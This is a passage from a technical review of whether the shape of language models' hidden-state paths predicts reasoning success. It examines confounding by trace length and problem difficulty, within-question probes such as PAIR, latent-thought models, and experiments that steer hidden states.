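Its residuals from the main correction also still fell moderately with length. Least squares leaves residuals with no *linear* correlation with log N, but a curved relationship can remain. Since harder problems have longer traces, a measure that still falls with length will also tend to fall with difficulty. Part of the −0.52 therefore probably reflects an effect of length that the linear fit did not remove.

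### Coupling to difficulty and prediction of success

A measure can vary with difficulty without separating a model's correct attempts from its failed ones. The main analysis averages over five attempts, mixing correct and failed traces, so it can't show whether the two differ. For the 7-billion-parameter R1 model on code, about 80% of the variation in directness was between problems and about 20% was between attempts at the same problem.

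Models fail more often on harder problems, and on code the harder problems have more direct corrected paths. Other things being equal, higher corrected directness might therefore predict failure when problems are pooled. By contrast, Vilas and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues associate straighter movement with success.

The correlation on code was about as strong over the first 10% of the trace as over the whole trace. This suggests that the path reflects the kind of problem more than how the attempt is going.

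Gjølbye and colleagues did repeat the analysis for correct and failed traces separately. These are the median correlations between corrected directness and difficulty:

| Domain | Models | All traces | Correct only | Failed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Reasoning | +0.41 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Code | Baseline | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Mathematics | Reasoning | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Mathematics | Baseline | −0.11 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
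| Satisfiability | Reasoning | +0.26 | +0.51 | +0.31 |
| Satisfiability | Baseline | +0.24 | +0.23 | +0.16 |

The result on code holds among correct traces alone, so the higher failure rate on hard problems does not fully explain it. The result is much weaker among failed traces.

Oddly, the correlation in the satisfiability row for reasoning models is higher in both subsets than in the full set. This could happen if failed traces are less direct than correct ones of similar difficulty and length. Failures become more common as puzzles get harder, so they would lower the average directness at the hard end and weaken the overall correlation. That would be a real difference between correct and failed reasoning, but the table is only weak evidence for it, because the subsets contain different puzzles and, with two possible answers, some correct traces are lucky guesses.

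Each reasoning model solved at least 257 of the 500 code problems at least once and failed at least 309 at least once, so at least 66 problems have both outcomes. Comparing corrected directness between correct and failed attempts at the same problem would eliminate difficulty as a confounder. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but its traces and hidden states are public.

### Length as a cause or a consequence

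Whether to correct for length depends on why traces get long. If difficulty causes both long traces and errors, and the extra tokens change the geometric measures only because of how they are calculated, then the correlation between geometry and correctness is misleading without the correction.

A trace may be long because the model wandered, so correcting for length can remove some of the signal in a path measure. Suppose wandering accounts for half of the variation in log length, unrelated causes account for the other half, and a path measure captures wandering perfectly. Once corrected for length, the measure shares only half of its variance with wandering. If wandering explained all the variation in log length, the correction would leave nothing of the measure.

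*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that the number of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted whether Qwen3-8B was right on MATH-500 with an AUROC of 0.81. Correcting for length reduced this to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, while the number of hedges relative to length had an AUROC of 0.61. The paper concludes that hedge counts predict correctness only because they track length. But a model in trouble may hedge and then try something else, which makes the trace longer. Correcting for length would then also remove evidence that the model was in trouble.

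Correcting for length can also create a relationship that wasn't there. Suppose difficulty and wandering both lengthen a trace but are unrelated. If an easy problem and a hard one both produce 10,000 tokens, the model probably wandered more on the easy one, since that problem needed less text. Among traces of equal length, harder problems will therefore seem to have more direct paths. If difficulty and wandering contribute equally to length, the corrected correlation between difficulty and directness would be +0.71, even though the model wanders just as much on hard problems as on easy ones. The results of Gjølbye and colleagues can't rule out this explanation for their sign reversal.

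In *ShorterBetter*, failed attempts were much longer than correct attempts at the same question, so length reflects more than difficulty. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) also found that shorter traces went with higher accuracy within a question. It then tested a possible reason, the share of steps in branches that the model later abandoned. This share predicted correctness more strongly and consistently than length did, across ten models and several levels of difficulty. Devic and colleagues report that trace length remains a useful confidence signal after adjustment for difficulty.

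*ThinknCheck* (2026), by contrast, argues that length isn't causal. It studied a small model that checks claims against documents and found that accuracy was highest for medium-length reasoning, which it attributes to difficulty. However, comparing traces on different claims can't establish that explanation or rule out a causal effect of length.

I think the within-question results show that some of the length comes from how the attempt went, so full correction probably removes some real signal. Difficulty clearly matters as well, so neither the raw nor the corrected value can be taken as the true size of an effect. The true size may not lie between them either, because correction can create relationships.

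A regression can also correct for length and difficulty together. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) models each feature of a trace's text as a sum of effects for correctness, log length, the model and the individual problem. The problem effects account for difficulty without a difficulty scale, and the correctness coefficient gives the difference between correct and wrong traces of equal length. Wrong traces had more hedging for their length on one set of tasks, with no clear difference on another. Repetition of five-word phrases differed clearly only on the second set. The same model would work for directness or turning angle, though it still treats length only as something to correct for.

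It also avoids a problem with reusing the correction from Gjølbye and colleagues to choose between attempts. Their line describes how directness changes with trace length across problems. Directness may change with length at a different rate between attempts at the same problem, in which case the correction would be too large or too small.

### Trace length as a predictor on its own

Length is a harder baseline for path measures to beat on open-ended mathematics than on multiple-choice questions. Across eight models in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, the AUROC of length alone ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics and from 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. The author's explanation is that length varies more in open-ended mathematics and follows difficulty closely. Much of the work on hidden-state paths uses this kind of problem.

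The strength of the relationship between length and accuracy also differs between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's MATH-500 traces into ten equal groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93% in the third and fourth groups and fell to 44% in the longest. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model fell from 91% to 24%. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was still 84% accurate in its longest group, only a few points below its best. For the first two models, accuracy rose with length before it fell, so a baseline that assumes accuracy always falls with length would understate how well length can predict correctness.

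On some tasks, longer traces score slightly higher. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 on the longest. But correlations between length and score were weak, below 0.2 even for the two models where they were statistically significant.

*U-Space* shows what happens to other predictors when length can no longer help. It divided the responses of three reasoning models on four benchmarks into ten groups of similar length, calculated the AUROC inside each group, and averaged the results:

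| Score | Ordinary AUROC | Within length groups |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| TokUR | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Feature-Gaps | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Average token entropy | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| U-Lens | 0.71 | 0.69 |

TokUR runs the model again with slightly altered weights, and Feature-Gaps is a trained direction in the hidden states. Both look about as good as token entropy or slightly better until length is controlled for, and then they fall behind it. U-Lens, the paper's proposed method, multiplies token entropy by a measure of how strongly the hidden state at the end of the reasoning points towards words that express doubt. Its AUROC barely falls under the length control, so hidden states can contain information about correctness that length doesn't. But U-Lens uses a single state rather than the shape of a path. Each AUROC also compares responses to different questions, so difficulty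 may still contribute to it even when responses are equally long.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, set a stricter standard. They decided before evaluating their probes that a probe would count as using information in the hidden states only if it beat the best baseline without hidden states by 0.05 AUROC. On hard mathematics problems, a probe that took the sequence of steps as input reached 0.81 for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. A classifier using eleven text features, such as the number and length of sentences, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe was reliably better, but by less than the required 0.05 for both models.

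They also tried to locate the step after which an attempt almost never succeeds, by having the model continue each trace many times from different points. This step tends to come late, so their baseline predicted a late step from the length of the trace. No single probe was more accurate than this baseline. For Qwen3-4B, a probe trained for this task was less accurate in all ten runs. An average of five such probes was more accurate than the baseline, but only under one of two training settings.

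### What to report with a path measure

Gjølbye and colleagues recommend reporting raw and length-corrected values together and checking whether the corrected values still depend on length. Correction may remove a real effect, and readers need the raw values to judge how much the result depends on the correction. The check should be a plot rather than a single correlation, because residuals that are high for short and long traces but low in between can have zero correlation with length. Repeating the analysis with a different fitted curve and with groups of traces of similar length is also worthwhile. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* cites a 2025 warning by Vashurin and colleagues that a linear correction may not be enough for multi-step reasoning.

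Studies that predict success also need a length-only baseline that is tested on the same traces and can fit a non-linear relationship. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, which studies programming tasks, is a good model, although it uses prompt length. It reports AUROCs for the raw hidden states, for length alone, and for the hidden states after subtracting the linear effect of length from every coordinate. This subtraction lowered the hidden-state AUROC by only 0.04. Non-linear baselines did no better than the simple length baseline.

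If a trace runs out of tokens before giving an answer, most studies count it as wrong or drop it. Counting it as wrong makes the length baseline look more predictive, even though some of those traces might have reached the right answer. Studies should therefore report how many traces hit the token limit and whether the results change when those traces are excluded.

Showing that a feature predicts correctness better than length does is still a weaker result than showing that it improves a prediction that already uses length. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* measures this improvement directly. On school arithmetic, length features had an AUROC of 0.69, which rose to 0.73 with confidence features. Adding hidden states raised it to 0.80, a gain of 0.07 with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.11. On a set of logic problems, the baseline also included the depth of the required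 proof and the length of the prompt as measures of difficulty. Hidden states still added 0.11 on the original 680 questions, but only 0.03 on 599 new ones, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.10.

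## Experiments that fix the question, the number of steps or the path

Regression removes the effect of trace length or difficulty only as well as the fitted curve describes that effect. An experiment can instead compare attempts at a single question, give every path the same number of points, or keep an argument's logic while changing its wording. Researchers have also pushed hidden states in a chosen direction while the model writes, to see whether its answers change. Only one of these experiments compares the curvature of correct and failed paths, and there was almost no difference.

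### Successful and failed attempts at one question

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, sampled 32 traces per question from four open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and a BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) logic task about three objects. They began with an ordinary probe that predicts correctness from the hidden state 15% of the way through a trace. On questions it hadn't trained on, its average AUROCs were:

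| Benchmark | Across questions | Within questions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| BBH | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Most of the early signal therefore came from the question. The one clear exception was the R1-distilled Llama model on GSM8K, where the AUROC fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. Because the probe was trained on labels across questions, it may not have learned to detect differences between attempts at the same question, and early states could still contain such differences.

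In a related test on GSM8K, He and colleagues cut traces off at various points and made the model answer immediately, 128 times each. When the cut came early, almost none of the answers were right, but a classifier could already predict fairly well whether the full trace would succeed. The classifier had probably learned which questions the model tends to solve.

Their own method, PAIR, trains on pairs of states, one from a successful trace and one from a failed trace of the same question. It scores each state h as w·h and fits the direction w to make w·(h⁺ − h⁻) positive, where h⁺ comes from the successful trace and h⁻ from the failed one. Anything the question adds equally to both states cancels in the subtraction.

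PAIR also matches the states by how far along they are. Step 2 may set up the problem in one solution and contain the main calculation in another, so PAIR divides every trace into K phases. In a trace with L steps, step j belongs to phase

1 + round((j − 1)(K − 1)/(L − 1))

PAIR represents each step by the average of its last four token states and learns a separate direction for each phase. With five phases, a three-step solution has one step in each of phases 1, 3 and 5, and a ten-step solution has two in every phase.

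Successful and failed traces were easiest to separate in the last phase, so He and colleagues used that phase's score to choose the best of 32 traces. The table compares PAIR with an ordinary probe on the state just before the answer, averaged over the four models:

| Benchmark | PAIR: within-question AUROC | Probe: within-question AUROC | PAIR: accuracy of chosen trace | Probe: accuracy of chosen trace |
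|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.76 | 0.61 | 88.1% | 79.3% |
| MATH-500 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 73.3% | 70.8% |
| BBH | 0.82 | 0.77 | 96.3% | 93.0% |

Question difficulty can't explain these AUROCs, so they are some of the best evidence that hidden states contain information about the attempt. But the last phase ends just before a concluding phrase, and the prompt includes an instruction to finish with "Therefore, the answer is". The model has usually worked out its result by then, so the score may reflect how settled that result is and contain little information about the reasoning path.

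PAIR's advantage over the ordinary probe may also come from its training data. The probe was trained on one trace per question, while PAIR was trained on up to 128 pairs per question. A probe trained on all the sampled traces would have been a fairer comparison.

Length remains a possible explanation too, since the paper has no length baseline. Sun and colleagues found that a linear classifier can tell which numbered step a state belongs to, with accuracy above 0.9 at the best layers. In the last phase, the step number equals the number of steps in the solution, so PAIR could favour shorter solutions without using anything else in the state.

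Some failures may also have been formatting problems, because answers the checker couldn't parse counted as wrong. With PAIR, Qwen3-4B scored 84.7% on MATH-500 but only 80.7% on GSM8K, which is much easier. PAIR's highest AUROC on GSM8K, 0.91, was for this model, so PAIR may partly detect answers the checker couldn't parse.

The paper doesn't compare PAIR with a majority vote on these benchmarks. In a separate test on MMLU, a majority vote over 32 Llama answers was right on 75.0% of the questions, and at least one of the 32 was right on 97.4%. A better way to choose among the answers could therefore raise accuracy, but He and colleagues didn't try PAIR in that test.

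PAIR measures where a state lies, not how fast the path moves or how sharply it turns. Its results support reading hidden states within a question but don't show that the shape of the path adds anything.

### Review and failed branches in the text

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* also compares attempts at the same question, but it uses only the text, so it could include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini, closed models whose reasoning was visible. Ten models each wrote 16 traces for every question in GPQA Diamond and a set of 300 competition mathematics questions.

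To hold the question fixed, the paper subtracts each question's average from the values for its attempts. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a question are correct, and the average length is 12,000 characters. After the subtraction, a correct attempt of 10,000 characters has a length of −2,000 and a correctness of +0.5. The paper calculates correlations from these differences.

One language model labelled each part of a trace as progress or review, where review includes checking, restating and backtracking. Another drew the trace as a graph and marked the abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is the share of nodes in the graph that were abandoned, so 4 abandoned nodes out of 16 give 0.25.

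For most models, greater length and a larger share of review were both associated with wrong answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in mathematics, where a larger share of review was associated with correct answers. The failed-step fraction correlated significantly and negatively with correctness for all ten models on both benchmarks. In mathematics, the correlations for all three measures were most consistent on the three hardest of the six difficulty levels.

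Among responses to the same question, more review was mostly associated with lower accuracy, possibly because models review more after something has gone wrong. This complicates the view of Minegishi and colleagues that cycles in reasoning graphs, which are returns to earlier states, are a sign of useful reconsideration.

The way a trace ends could influence the failed-step fraction, because the model that draws the graph reads the whole trace and may count different branches as failed. The paper explains that the label refers to abandoned attempts rather than wrong steps, and that a trace with a wrong answer can have no failed nodes. This reduces the problem but may not remove it. The paper's mixed-effects regressions also include only one measure at a time, so they don't show how much the fraction improves prediction beyond length.

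The paper then uses the fraction to choose among 64 traces per problem. This raised accuracy by up to 10% on AIME 2025, or about three of its 30 problems. The paper presents this as causal evidence, but choosing a finished trace doesn't change how the model produced it, so the experiment only tests whether the fraction predicts correct answers.

Deleting the failed branches from incorrect traces is closer to a causal test, and it improved accuracy substantially. This suggests that abandoned attempts continue to impair the model's later reasoning. Failed branches would also make the hidden-state path longer and probably less direct, but the longer path is a by-product if the harm comes from text that stays in the context.

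### Six latent thoughts in every path

*Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* removes the effect of path length by fixing the number of steps. Its COCONUT model, built on GPT-2, produces two latent thoughts for each of three reasoning stages, so every path has six points, however hard the question is. To get different attempts at the same GSM8K question, the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network while it produced the thoughts.

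| Measure | Correct | Incorrect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total turning angle, in radians | 9.32 | 9.38 | 0.161 |
| Directness | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.637 |
| Cosine similarity of neighbouring thoughts | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.074 |
| Spread around the path's centre | 19.81 | 19.39 | 0.023 |

Six points have four turning angles, so the average turn is about 134 degrees in both groups, with a difference of less than one degree. If the values in each group follow a bell curve, this difference corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.53. The spread has a slightly higher AUROC, about 0.55.

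The size of the difference in turning angle matters more than its p-value. The reported p-values and effect sizes imply a sample much smaller than the 3,014 answers in the evaluation set. With the full set, the same difference would probably have been statistically significant, but it would have been no more useful for prediction.

The large turning angle probably comes from the model's format. The paper's plots show that the two thoughts of each stage fall into separate clusters, so the path jumps back and forth between them. A path through independent points around one centre turns by 120 degrees on average, and a path that alternates exactly between two points turns by 180, so a path through points scattered around two alternating centres falls in between. Such a path starts in one cluster and ends in the other, so its net movement is about one step out of five. This gives an expected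 directness of 0.2, close to the observed values. Most of the measured shape therefore seems to come from the alternation, leaving little that could indicate whether the answer is correct.

The null result is still informative about length. The comparison pooled different questions, so curvature could have separated the groups by tracking difficulty, but it didn't. Information about difficulty seems to have been available. The paper's classifier correctly labelled 76% of correct answers and 73% of failed ones. But when it was used to choose among 32 attempts at each question, accuracy was 31.4%, compared with 31.1% for a single attempt. At least one of the 32 attempts was right on 44.4% of the questions, so the classifier had apparently learned to recognise solvable questions rather than good attempts.

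If path measures in written reasoning get much of their pooled predictive power from length, they should lose that power when all paths have six points. The COCONUT result fits this explanation but can't establish it, because the model also differs from a written-reasoning model in other ways. The model, GPT-2, is small and old, and training rewarded only the text, so nothing encouraged the latent thoughts of correct and failed attempts to take different shapes. The model can also answer some questions without these thoughts. With five attempts per question, it got at least one right on 39.2% of questions normally and on 12.6% when pure noise replaced the thoughts.

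Unlike a path of six thoughts, a written trace can also go on for thousands of tokens, abandon an approach or stop early. The result is therefore evidence against low curvature as a general property of correct computation in language models, but it leaves open whether curvature matters in written reasoning.

### The same logic in different words

Curvature can contain information about reasoning without predicting success. *The Geometry of Reasoning: Flowing Logics in Representation Space* (a different paper from the one that proposed GeoR) uses arguments that have the same logical form but differ in topic and language. For example, "If it rains, the match is off. It is raining. So the match is off" has the same form as a German argument about a bank that closes on public holidays.

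The paper adds one statement at a time and records the model's representation of all the text so far. It then compares the resulting paths by their positions, the steps between positions, and their Menger curvature. Positions were most alike when texts shared a topic, while steps and curvature were most alike when texts shared a logical form, even across unrelated topics and languages. Shuffling the statements removed the similarity in steps and curvature but preserved the similarity in positions. The experiments used Qwen and Llama models.

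Taking the difference between neighbouring points removes much of what they share, including the topic, just as PAIR's subtraction removes what two attempts share because of their question. What remains may still reflect something simpler than logic, because texts with the same logical form also have the same sequence of sentence types, such as a conditional, a fact and a conclusion, and shuffling disrupts that sequence too. An invalid argument with the same sentence types would be a useful test: "If it rains, the match is off. The match is off. So it is raining." If its steps and curvature matched those of the valid argument, they would reflect the pattern of the sentences rather than whether the conclusion follows.

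The paper also argues that these paths form a smooth flow rather than a random walk over a graph. Part of the smoothness may come from how the paper builds the paths, since each point represents the earlier text plus one new statement. One option the paper allows is to average over all the tokens. If the statements are equally long, the twentieth can then move the average only a twentieth of the way towards that statement's own average.

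Even if curvature tracks logic, it may not predict success. Two correct proofs can have different logical forms and therefore different curvature. Two attempts can also have the same form and nearly the same curvature, with one wrong because it contains 8 × 7 = 54. The paper measures how similar two paths are, which doesn't show whether correct paths bend more or less than failed ones. Predicting success this way would require knowing the logical form of a correct solution in advance, and correct solutions may take many forms.

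### Steering towards successful solutions

Steering means changing a model's hidden states while it generates text. Sun and colleagues, who also predicted correctness from the last steps of a solution, used steering to pull solutions towards an "ideal" path. They computed this path by averaging the states before each step label over correct GSM8K training solutions. When a state in a new solution was too far from the average, or smaller deviations had added up, they moved it part of the way back.

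The paper reports accuracy and the rates at which steering fixed wrong answers and preserved correct ones. These percentages fit the following numbers of questions:

| Steps in the original solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers fixed | Answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 85.9% | 84.7% | 13 | 17 |
| 5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 7 | 7 |
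| 6 | 75.4% | 83.0% | 14 | 1 |
| 7 | 67.7% | 75.4% | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 77.4% | 74.2% | 1 | 2 |

The gains of 7.6 and 7.7 points for solutions with six and seven steps are unlikely to be chance, because steering corrected 20 wrong answers and made only 2 correct ones wrong. Sun and colleagues conclude that steering helps most with long, error-prone solutions. The eight-step group doesn't fit this pattern, but it has only about 31 questions.

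Across all seven groups, steering fixed 49 answers and broke 36, a net gain of about one percentage point. If fixing and breaking were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The method would therefore require predicting which solutions will take six or seven steps.

It is also unclear whether the target has to come from *correct* solutions. The model solves about 84% of these questions, so the average correct path must be close to the average of all paths. Steering may help by making unusual solutions more typical. Steering towards the average failed path, or by the same distance in a random direction, could settle this, but Sun and colleagues don't report either test.

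Interventions on the text had larger side effects. Adding "Wait, let me double check." to every solution just before the model gave its answer lowered accuracy by 30.5 points. Adding it only to the 12% of solutions that a correctness classifier flagged reduced the loss to 0.7 points. The best selective insertion, a new step label, raised accuracy by 0.9 points. It corrected 26 of the 90 wrong answers among the flagged solutions but made 14 correct answers wrong.

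The same paper changes the length of solutions by moving the model's states towards or away from those that precede a final answer. At strengths up to 0.4, this lengthened or shortened the reasoning but changed accuracy by only about one point. Above roughly 0.8, the model repeated its steps in loops. The results at low strength suggest that length by itself has little effect on whether the model solves these fairly easy problems. They are weaker evidence about hard problems, where extra reasoning may help more.

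He and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the directions that PAIR had learned. They pushed a state only if its score fell below that of three quarters of successful training states, and they limited the size of the push. The percentages again imply the numbers of answers fixed and broken:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers fixed | Answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
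| GSM8K | 79.3% | 84.6% | 12 | 4 |
| MATH-500 | 42.0% | 47.3% | 11 | 3 |
| BBH | 74.6% | 76.0% | 11 | 10 |

These counts assume 150 questions for each mathematics benchmark and 75 for BBH. The paper mentions 500 test questions for GSM8K, but its percentages don't fit that number. On BBH, steering made almost as many correct answers wrong as it made wrong answers correct, which could happen if it merely disturbed the model. The paper doesn't compare this steering with steering in random directions either.

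Steering only in the first phase gave the same accuracy on MATH-500 and BBH as steering throughout. Steering only in the last listed phase changed no answers on the mathematics benchmarks and slightly lowered accuracy on BBH. Late states are the best predictors of success, but they may be a poor place to influence it. He et al. explain that late states are closer to the outcome, while an early push can affect more of the remaining solution.

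### Steering along a difficulty direction

Gjølbye and colleagues tried to change path geometry itself. Their main study had found that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B follows more direct paths on harder code problems once they correct for length. They located the direction in its hidden states that best predicts difficulty and added it to every state during the reasoning, at nine strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. If this direction controlled the geometry, the correlation between difficulty and corrected directness should have changed steadily with the strength. It didn't. Here are three of the nine strengths, alongside two control directions:

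| Strength | Difficulty direction | Random direction | Orthogonal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| +3 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

At a strength of 0, none of the three conditions changes the model, yet the correlations range from 0.32 to 0.53. Variation between runs is therefore large enough to hide a moderate effect.

The intervention was also poorly suited to changing directness. Adding the same vector to every state at a layer moves the whole path without changing its shape at that layer. For example, shifting the path (0,0), (3,0), (3,4), (0,4) ten units to the right leaves its step sizes, turning angles and curvatures unchanged. The shape can change only indirectly, if the added vector alters the text or if later layers respond differently to different tokens.

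The average reasoning length stayed between about 38,000 and 41,000 tokens in all conditions, which the paper takes as a sign that steering didn't affect length. But the main experiments had a limit of 32,768 tokens, so either the steering runs used a higher limit or the table uses a different unit. If many runs reached a limit, the average length could hardly have changed.

Gjølbye and colleagues also removed the difficulty direction from the recorded states, and the correlation between difficulty and corrected directness barely changed. They then removed further directions until a linear probe could no longer predict difficulty, which took three rounds on code and six on mathematics. The correlation went from 0.4829 to 0.4828 on code and from 0.1734 to 0.1737 on mathematics.

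These results show that directness doesn't depend on the few directions that a linear probe uses to read difficulty, but they don't support the conclusion that the difficulty direction plays no part in producing the geometry. Directness depends on distances across all 3,584 dimensions of each state. Removing a handful of directions usually changes those distances very little, whatever role the directions play while the model is generating.

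A final experiment took directions from the reasoning model that were linked to behaviours such as changing strategy, and used them to steer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This produced no steady change in directness, accuracy or length.

### Why successful steering doesn't show that shape matters

When steering turns a wrong answer into a right one, it also changes the text. The model computes all later states from the new text, so the content of the reasoning, its length and the shape of the path can all change together. Neither He and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report the curvature or speed of the steered paths. Even if those paths were straighter, the straightness could result from better reasoning rather than cause it. A model that stops hesitating may write more predictable sentences, which tend to have straighter paths.

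The layer also matters. He and colleagues steer at the last layer, and Sun and colleagues appear to do the same when they pull solutions towards the ideal path. In a standard language model, the last layer's output is used only to choose the next token, so moving a state there can help only by changing that token. Just before a step label, the change could make the model start another step instead of giving the answer. Steering there also makes the recorded path straighter or more bent, but choosing the same tokens directly would have the same effect on the answer.

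To test whether a path's shape affects accuracy, an experiment would have to change the shape without changing the reasoning. One could split long sentences or add line breaks, keeping the argument the same, and then let the model continue. If curvature changed but accuracy did not, curvature would be unlikely to cause correct answers. One could also push the hidden states in the middle layers by equal distances in many directions, some of which would bend the path more than others. If, among traces of similar length on the same questions, accuracy changed with curvature regardless of the direction of the push, curvature would become a plausible cause.
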